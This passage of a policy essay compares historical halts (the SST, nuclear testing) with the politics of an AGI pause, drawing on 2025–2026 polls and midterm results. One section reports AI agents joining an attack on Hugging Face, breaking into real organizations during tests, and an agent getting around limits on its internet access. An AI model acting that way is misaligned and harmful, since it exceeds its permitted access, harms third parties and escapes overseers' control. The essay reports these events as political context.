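Talk of a race was far more prominent in the debate over the supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner meant to fly faster than sound. In 1962, Britain and France agreed to build the Concorde together. In June 1963, a day after Pan Am said it would take options on Concordes, Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better SST. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs, and at the end of 1966 it chose Boeing's design. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968 and the Concorde two months later, when Boeing had not yet finished a prototype.

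Nixon told the country in 1969 that it had to build a supersonic airliner, the SST, to stay ahead in air transport. Supporters expected airlines to buy about 500 American SSTs. They warned that if Congress stopped the project, the airlines would buy foreign ones instead, and the country would lose exports, tens of thousands of jobs and its lead in aviation.

Opponents complained about the sonic boom, the loud noise people hear when the shock wave from a plane flying faster than sound reaches them. In 1964 the government had flown military jets over Oklahoma City to produce 1,253 booms in six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. William Proxmire, the Wisconsin Democrat who led the opposition in the Senate, focused on the cost. Economists who disagreed as widely as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed the subsidy. Richard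 Garwin, a physicist who had led a secret review of the SST for the White House, testified against it. In early 1971 another scientist warned that exhaust from a fleet of SSTs might damage the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer.

In March 1971 the House voted narrowly to end funding for an American supersonic airliner, and the Senate agreed, 51–46. House votes on spending amendments had often been anonymous, but a new rule put members' names on the record this time. Those who voted to end the funding evidently didn't think that falling behind France would ruin them politically. Two months later the House reversed itself by four votes. Boeing's chairman then said that restarting the project would cost at least $500 million more, and the Senate rejected the funding again, 58–37.

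Boeing laid off about 7,000 people. Unemployment in Seattle was already above 10 percent, and nobody compensated the city for the lost work. Washington's two senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, had fought hard for the plane, so their voters had little reason to blame them. The senators who had voted against it represented other states, including Proxmire, who won reelection in 1976 with more than 70 percent of the vote.

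The predicted defeat in the market never came. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options on the Concorde in January 1973, and that spring the government banned civilian supersonic flights over land. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in June. Oil prices rose sharply that autumn, making planes that burned so much fuel per passenger even less economical. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months, while Boeing made its money on the slower 747.

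Congress was partly lucky, since nobody voting in March 1971 could have known about the oil shock. But the economists had doubted that the plane could pay for itself even before fuel prices rose. The SST shows that American politicians can publicly lose a technology race without suffering for it, as long as the technology turns out not to be worth having. An AI model that wrote better software or designed new drugs would be harder to dismiss.

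### A test moratorium inside a spending bill

Congress also began the current pause in American nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October 1990, and a year later Gorbachev announced a moratorium, which Russia continued. In 1992 Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, joined two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska and Majority Leader George Mitchell, in sponsoring an amendment that stopped all American tests for nine months. It then allowed no more than 15 tests before the end of September 1996, mainly to check the safety and reliability of warheads. After that the United States could test only if another country did.

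President George H. W. Bush objected to the limits on nuclear testing, and his officials said the country would need tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. But the sponsors had attached the amendment to an energy and water spending bill that also contained $517 million for the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, Bush's home state. He signed the bill on October 2, 1992, a month before the presidential election and nine days after the last American nuclear test.

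With the Cold War over, few voters worried about a gap in nuclear testing. Bush lost the 1992 election because of the economy and Ross Perot's third-candidate run, and it is hard to find anyone who blamed the moratorium. Stopping was much safer politically than in 1958, when Eisenhower agreed to a pause a year after Sputnik.

Bill Clinton had to decide in 1993 whether to use the 15 permitted nuclear tests. That July he extended the moratorium on the condition that no other country tested. China tested in October. Clinton ordered the government to prepare for a possible test but never held one, and he extended the moratorium again in 1994 and 1995. France broke its own moratorium with six tests in 1995 and 1996. These foreign tests put little pressure on Clinton because the United States had already conducted about 1,000 tests and had little to learn from a rival's next one.

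### Paying the weapons laboratories

American weapons designers stood to lose the nuclear tests on which they had built their careers. Congress and Clinton gave them an alternative in the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which Congress established in late 1993. Its scientists keep old warheads in working order without exploding them. They take weapons apart to look for signs of aging, simulate explosions on supercomputers, and use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a nuclear chain reaction.

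The administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the stewardship program. Livermore, once Teller's laboratory, got the National Ignition Facility, a laser complex that eventually cost about $3.5 billion. Sandia got the first computer to perform a trillion calculations a second. The laboratory directors had been reluctant to give up even very small explosions, but in August 1995 they accepted Clinton's decision to seek a ban on all of them. Stewardship was therefore partly a side payment, like the safeguards the Joint Chiefs obtained from Kennedy in 1963, although it funded a replacement for testing rather than more underground tests.

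Each year since the mid-1990s, the directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories have reported to the government on the state of the arsenal, and no president has concluded from their reports that the country had to resume testing. A 2006 study found that the plutonium cores of most warheads should last at least 85 years. Critics reasonably reply that nobody can be certain about a weapon that has never been exploded in its present condition. But it mattered more to the politicians who stopped testing that nothing visibly went wrong.

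### How the halt survived the Senate

In September 1996 Clinton became the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to hold hearings on it. Democrats kept demanding a vote, and at the end of September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one within two weeks. By then the Republican senator Jon Kyl had helped line up more than the 34 votes needed to defeat the treaty.

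The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, but six former secretaries of defense opposed it. The laboratory directors gave it only lukewarm support despite the money they had received, telling senators that stewardship was promising but unproven. Paul Robinson of Sandia went further and said the country would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it stopped testing completely while others carried out explosions too small to detect. On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty 48–51, with only four Republicans in favor.

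The Senate's rejection of the test ban was a humiliating defeat for Clinton, but he could not run again, and polls showed that roughly four in five Americans wanted a ban. Vice President Al Gore, who was running to succeed him, quickly released a television advertisement attacking the decision. Like Johnson in 1964, Gore thought that supporting a test ban would win more votes than opposing one.

American tests did not resume. Clinton said the moratorium would continue, and George W. Bush said during his campaign that he would keep it even though he opposed the treaty. A third of the Senate can block a treaty but can't make a president test. To resume, a president would have to order the tests, find the money and prepare a site in Nevada. The law no longer prohibited testing, because India's tests in May 1998 had met the 1992 condition that another country test first. Since then, the moratorium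 has continued only because each president has chosen not to end it. American presidents did not resume testing even after North Korea conducted six tests between 2006 and 2017.

Other countries largely stopped testing too. On August 31, 2026, the head of the organization that oversees the test ban treaty said there had been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

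### Trump's order to resume

The moratorium faced its most serious challenge on October 30, 2025, shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to match other countries and "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis." Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Pentagon does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question.

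Objections to resuming nuclear tests came quickly. Dina Titus, a House Democrat who represents part of Las Vegas, promised a bill to stop them. Experts told Losey (2025) that if the United States held full nuclear tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. Staying ahead in the race was therefore an argument for keeping the halt.

In February 2026 the administration accused China of secretly exploding a nuclear device at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. China denies it. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismographs inconclusive. In March Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the government had not decided "how or what any testing program would look like," according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out any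 kind of underground test, and he said that Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage," a phrase Robinson had used in 1999. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the stewardship program, used chemical explosives to set off a large underground explosion in Nevada. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment was meant to help detect nuclear tests muffled by a large chamber, a method that it says China used. The same method had worried Eisenhower's advisers in 1959. The government had still not said clearly whether nuclear explosions would follow, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer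 test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

As of early December 2026, 13 months after Trump's announcement on nuclear testing, the United States is not publicly known to have conducted a nuclear explosion since the halt began. Nobody outside the government can say how much of the delay is due to the vagueness of the order, engineering work or second thoughts. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban treaty, describes substantial opposition to testing among the public and in Congress. Whatever the reason for the delay, after 34 years the leader who wants to end the halt bears the political and practical burden.

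### Why these halts were cheap

The table compares the conditions of each halt with those an AGI pause would face. A condition scores one point if it keeps the political damage to the leader small, and a mixed condition scores half a point. The scores are judgments and weight every condition equally.

| Condition | Germ weapons, 1969 | SST, 1971 | Nuclear tests, 1992 | AGI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
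| Military value | Low for a nuclear power (1) | None (1) | Some, but existing warheads worked (½) | Possibly decisive (0) |
| Commercial stakes | Almost none (1) | Large hopes that depended on a subsidy (½) | Almost none (1) | Enormous (0) |
| Concentrated losers | Two sites, both given new work (1) | Boeing and Seattle, given nothing (0) | Laboratories, generously funded (1) | AI developers, chip makers and their investors (0) |
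| Rival's progress | Hidden (1) | Visible, then disappointing (½) | Mostly visible, but little threat to the American lead (½) | Visible whenever a rival releases a model (0) |
| New decisions needed to continue | None (1) | None (1) | Several until 1996, then none (½) | Depends on the order (0 to 1) |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **3½** | **0 to 1** |

The SST is the most encouraging case for supporters of an AI pause. Congress stopped the program without suffering politically, even though the decision hurt powerful interests, foreign competitors were visibly ahead, and the president supported the program. Evidently a halt can do little political harm to the people who order it without meeting every condition. But three cases are too few to establish which conditions matter most, especially since all three were chosen because they turned out well for the people who ordered them.

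Some of the AI scores would depend on how the president designed the pause. A law with no end date would need no renewal, although a later Congress could repeal it. A reciprocal pause that China kept would remove the embarrassment of new Chinese models. The government could also copy stockpile stewardship by paying AI companies to study their existing models and giving them enough computing power to attract good engineers. If half a point is fair for reciprocity and another half for compensation, the best version of an AGI pause scores 2. The president can't do much about the military value of AGI or the money investors expect from it.

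The earlier halts also differ from an AI pause in who paid for the work. The federal government funded the germ laboratories, most of the SST and all of the nuclear tests, so it could end them by cutting the funding. Boeing was legally free to finish its airliner but would not risk enough of its own money to do so. The leading AI companies raise their own money, so a president would have to forbid them to spend it on the work being paused.

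Each halt also left the country with a substitute that met most of the same need. Nuclear weapons deterred a germ attack, the 747 carried passengers across the Atlantic, and simulations helped keep old warheads reliable. Existing AI models might substitute for newer ones for a while. But a warhead that worked in 1992 can still do its job today, whereas a company stuck with a two-year-old model could lose its foreign customers to any competitor that had kept training.

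Nuclear testing is also slow to restart. The government has long estimated that a fully instrumented test would take two to three years to prepare, which gives opponents time to organize and a president time to reconsider. During an AGI pause, companies would keep their engineers on the payroll and their data centers running to serve customers, so they could begin a new training run within weeks of the order lapsing, perhaps before Congress had met to discuss it.

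## The charge of losing to China in American politics, 2025 and 2026

Congress let Britain and France beat the United States to a supersonic airliner, and few voters held it against anyone. A president who paused AI would face the charge of losing to China, a more dangerous rival than Britain or France, in a technology worth far more than the Concorde. Politicians and technology companies made this charge constantly in 2025 and 2026. The charge suited many officials and donors, but polls and the midterm elections give little sign that it made voters want faster AI development.

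### How the race became national policy

American companies began warning about Chinese AI soon after China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

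The charge soon became a standard reply to proposals for regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

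Trump made the race official policy in July 2025 with his AI Action Plan. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) quotes its opening line, that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." Trump's officials planned to remove regulations, discourage states from writing their own, speed up data center construction and have the government buy more AI, especially for the military. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the advice it sent them beforehand and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal.

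Officials disagree about what winning the race would mean. Some of Joe Biden's advisers feared that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Several of Trump's advisers have doubted that AGI is close. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack."

If Sacks is right about the race, a pause in AGI development would mainly hurt American business, because foreign customers would gradually switch from aging American models to newer Chinese ones. If Biden's advisers were right, a pause could leave the country permanently weaker. A politician can accuse a president of losing to China without saying which of these would happen.

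### Is China racing toward AGI?

The best argument for the charge is that AI may speed up its own development. A country only months ahead could then keep widening its lead, and a country that had paused might never catch up. Even people who want slower progress take this seriously. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

The main reply is that China's government isn't trying to build AGI first. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national strategy for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading useful AI through industry. In its five-year plan, released in March 2026, Beijing says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's scattered computing power into one project, as a serious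 national attempt would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion from investors, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

This is better evidence of what Beijing wants now than of what it would do during an American pause. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and the government might help them once it saw a chance to overtake the United States. But talk of a race can also make a rival less cautious. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

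### Break-ins by AI agents, and the companies' own pauses

The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) adds that agents from major companies also breached the websites of research institutions and government agencies. OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks in August. In September an agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also canceled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier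 training for several weeks. No government ordered these pauses, so no politician had to defend them.

### Trump's answer

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12, and Trump rejected it within days. Trump told reporters at his golf course in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was ahead of China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way," according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026). He conceded that "we could put guardrails," but said critics were warning of dangers that would never happen.

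On September 14, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that robots would not take over the world. Garekar also quotes a post in which he asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Like Sacks, Trump was inviting voters to suspect the executives' motives.

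Trump claimed both that China would win if America slowed down and that the danger was imaginary. The first claim is much weaker without the second, because someone who thinks engineers may lose control of a powerful AI system has little reason to want the United States to build it first. Opponents of a president who ordered a pause could therefore use the China charge most effectively if voters doubted the danger, but by September most voters did not doubt it.

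Trump also took steps that made him look active without slowing AI development. On September 25, after he met Xi Jinping in Washington, the administration announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue," Axios reported. On September 29 he signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force," according to Gizmodo.

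Reagan had answered the nuclear freeze movement in much the same way, with speeches and negotiations. It is hard to tell whether this approach helped Trump. In an AP-NORC poll that ended the day before he signed the accord, 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67 percent disapproved. Five weeks later his party lost both chambers of Congress, for many reasons besides AI.

### Support for a pause, and for the alternatives

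In 2023, long before the break-ins, a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters found that 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a cautious approach, commissioned the poll. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that the results seemed to show a gap between elite and popular opinion.

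Polls about a pause itself also find majority support. The table gives results from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and a Data for Progress survey reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

| Date and sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
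| July 30–August 4, 2025; 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% | 16% |
| June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, as the alternative to no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| June 10–11, 2026; the same voters | A ban on more powerful AI, as the alternative to mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
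| September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI until there are rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, similarly found that just under two thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove the technology is safe.

The two results from June 2026 are the most useful for predicting a real political fight. Voters strongly preferred a ban to no rules, but they preferred safety standards to a ban by three to one. A president who ordered a pause would face opponents who offered standards, since hardly any voters want no regulation. Those opponents could say that they also took the danger seriously and could deal with it without helping China.

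The advocacy groups' other questions are easier to agree with. In the same June survey, 82 percent said companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Agreeing required no sacrifice, and the question didn't mention what other countries might do in the meantime.

### What happens when pollsters mention China

The charge reflects public concern. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. Seventy-two percent chose 6 or higher, and 37 percent chose 10. The same share, 72 percent, rated their worry about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher.

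Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) suggests that for many people this concern is fairly mild. In a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent said it mattered little or not at all. The share who called it extremely or very important was higher among Republicans (54 percent) than Democrats (34 percent), and higher among people 65 and older (56 percent) than those under 30 (26 percent). Older Americans vote at higher rates, so the charge may matter more in an election than a survey of all adults would suggest.

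Pew also found that 36 percent thought China was ahead, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Confidence was already low in 2025, when 15 percent told Gallup they were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025).

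In 1963 Robert McNamara could tell senators that the United States could safely accept a test ban because it was well ahead. Few Americans now believe the country is well ahead in AI, so a president trying to justify a pause would have to prove the lead before using it as an argument.

Several pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and the race. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans whether they preferred "a careful controlled approach" or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that three quarters of respondents in each party chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a hawk could easily choose it.

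*Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) describes a fairer test by the polling firm Change Research, which asked 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026, about stricter rules that might let China take the lead in AI. A majority still wanted the rules. Republicans were less enthusiastic, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, even though a majority then also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

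Groups with very different interests have found similar results. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that guardrails were more popular than leading China in a poll commissioned in March 2026 by actors, musicians and writers who want protection from AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an academic experiment conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, including the United States and China. Researchers showed people packages of policies on AI in workplaces, policing and war, and varied the contents to see which parts affected their choices. People generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

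Rules might slow American companies a little, but a pause would certainly stop some of their work. The Change Research question also said only that China might take the lead, while during a real pause voters could see a Chinese model that had already taken it.

### How far a warning about China moves opinion

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group associated with the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, tested the effect of a warning about China in a survey conducted no later than mid-2024. At first, 66 percent of respondents wanted policies that limited rapid AI development and 19 percent wanted policies that allowed it. After the pollsters had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent.

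The lead for limits therefore shrank from 47 points to 17. If the same warning had moved Verasight's respondents as much, the lead for a temporary pause would have fallen from 51 points to 21. A majority could survive one warning that strong, but a president would face many, over months, from people voters trusted. The president would also respond to these warnings, whereas the survey included no response.

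This experiment was weak because the same people answered twice, and some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollsters were testing. A better design would give the warning to a random half of respondents and compare the two groups. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an earlier survey experiment on messages about an arms race with China and concludes that warning people about the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs.

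In the same conservative survey, 74 percent of Americans didn't trust China's Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. A reciprocal pause might win over fewer voters than its supporters expect, because many people would assume China was cheating. The president would need some way to show that it wasn't.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 adults conducted on September 16–18, 2026, days after Trump rejected a slowdown. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed to develop it to stay competitive, and to do so faster than China, yet they also wanted development to slow down. These wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough for the country to slow down and still stay ahead. Otherwise, a president who ordered a pause would have to disappoint people on one of them.

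### Opinion before and after the break-ins

Polls don't clearly show that the summer's break-ins frightened people into wanting slower AI. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the pace of AI. Fifty-seven percent said it was moving too fast, 26 percent said the pace was right and 2 percent said it was too slow. When AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question on September 24–28, 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

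The two polls are consistent with no change in opinion after the break-ins. The share answering "too fast" rose from 57 percent in March to 64 percent in September, but 15 percent of the people in the March poll weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, the share was 67 percent in March and 65 percent in September. The pollsters also recruited their samples differently, so small differences mean little.

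Stable opinion would be fairly good news for someone planning a pause. Fear after an accident tends to fade, but a wish for slower AI that dates back to 2023 probably doesn't depend on an accident. The break-ins may have changed how strongly people felt, or how often politicians talked about AI, more than how many people wanted it to slow down.

Few voters considered AI a top issue at the start of the summer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. By November, a majority called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question set a much lower bar, because voters could call any number of issues major factors instead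 of choosing only two.

The September poll also shows why a Republican president might worry more than a Democratic one about ordering a pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats but only 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Republicans were also more likely to consider competition with China highly important. A Republican who ordered a pause might find more support among the general public than among voters in the next Republican primary, as Ford did when negotiating SALT II.

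Slightly less than half of all adults called competing with China an extremely or very important goal for the government, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither party could count on voters to believe its claims about the danger of AI or the race with China.

### Two groups of AI donors

The companies' supporters fought their largest election battle through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would override state laws, while its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit (2026), which counted wins before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

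| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leading donors | The founders of Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

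Leading the Future's record looks better than it was. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that industry super PACs improve their win rates by spreading money among candidates who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

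Both groups spent most heavily on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He finished second, but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

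Leading the Future's victory over Bores brought it trouble. After objections from OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. In South Carolina, two groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

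Some politicians accepted the network's help and then disagreed with it on AI. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, who came out in favor of state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Presidents have similarly helped senators without winning their support on arms treaties.

### What the advertisements said

In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements warning that the United States was in an AI race with China. Leading the Future promised at its launch that year to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority," Transformer reported.

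Candidates seem to have heard much more about data centers, jobs and electricity bills than about the race with China. Even Leading the Future didn't always make the race its main line of attack. One of its early advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software the immigration agency ICE uses. That charge was more damaging in a Manhattan Democratic primary. There appears to be no published count of how often campaign advertisements mentioned China.

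Republican strategists concluded after the election that the charge had failed. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology and telecommunications companies, said "beat China" hadn't resonated where it needed to. Strategists often blame defeats on messages they already disliked, and nobody has shown that voters who heard this one behaved differently from those who didn't. But a wealthy group had good reason to use the charge in close races if its own research showed that the charge worked, and the group mostly stayed out of those races.

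The charge may have failed partly because nobody was threatening to stop AI. Someone opposing a local data center can say that America will build it elsewhere, but a president defending a national pause couldn't, which would make the accusation of helping China much easier to believe.

### What the midterm votes measured

On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities opposed to having a data center nearby, both nationally and in every Senate battleground.

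Opposition to data centers is only partly opposition to AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57 percent of voters preferred banning a local data center to allowing one without AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred the ban when the data center came with rules. About a third of the ban's supporters therefore seem to have been reacting to the lack of rules. But the rules included help for workers who lost their jobs, so these voters may have been more worried about employment than about losing control of AI.

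Even strong feelings about data centers often didn't decide votes. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new one in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but so did most people who were unhappy about the economy.

Trump himself and the cost of living explain much of the result. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump," and found that most voters disliked the effects of his tariffs and his decision to attack Iran. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, roughly four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to him, and most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections in any case.

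A president can't tell from the midterms how voters would treat a pause in AGI development, because no candidate had to defend one already in force, explain a fall in the stock market or answer for a new Chinese model. But the results show that politicians could call for much stricter rules on AI and win, despite two years of warnings about China. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, the sponsor of SB 1047, had each led a major state effort to regulate AI, and both won seats in the House.

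### Plans for the new Congress

The election frightened some of the officials who had been most swayed by the charge of losing to China. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, said members of Congress would now fear being at odds with voters more than they feared the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit. Representative Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and said that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for House Democrats.

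Casar's bill with Bernie Sanders is the clearest test of support for a pause. Besides banning superintelligence and pausing the most advanced AI, it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules and approve systems before companies deploy them. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

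Many Democrats want something milder. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, has promised rules for chatbots and more openness from companies. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, says federal legislation must preserve "American innovation and competitiveness." Democratic leaders could pass bills like these and tell worried voters they had acted.

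A bill to pause AI would also need Republican votes. With 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, supporters would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump would then probably veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Supporters would therefore need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and, with 259 Democrats in the House, as many as 31 there. In the Data for Progress poll, 63 percent of Republican voters supported the pause and the ban on superintelligence. Their representatives would have to vote against the position of a president of their own party, who says slowing down means losing to China.

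## Keeping an AGI pause in force through elections

A president might be able to order a pause quickly if the public were frightened. To keep it in force, the president would have to defend it for years to people who were losing money because of it and growing less afraid. Americans also elect a new House every two years, so any pause longer than that would face at least one election.

### How support wears away

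Public fear fades after a disaster. In New Orleans, hurricane protection went from a leading concern to a minor one within three years of Katrina, and concern about an AI accident that hurt fewer people might fade faster. A pause that worked would speed this up, because there would be no new accident to remind voters why the president had acted.

Chinese companies would meanwhile keep releasing models. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which topped a widely watched coding leaderboard within hours. David Sacks argued that this showed the United States should not slow AI with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A rival's announcement can cause alarm even when the rival is behind. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market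 value in one day. Almost two years later, Chinese models were still about six months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

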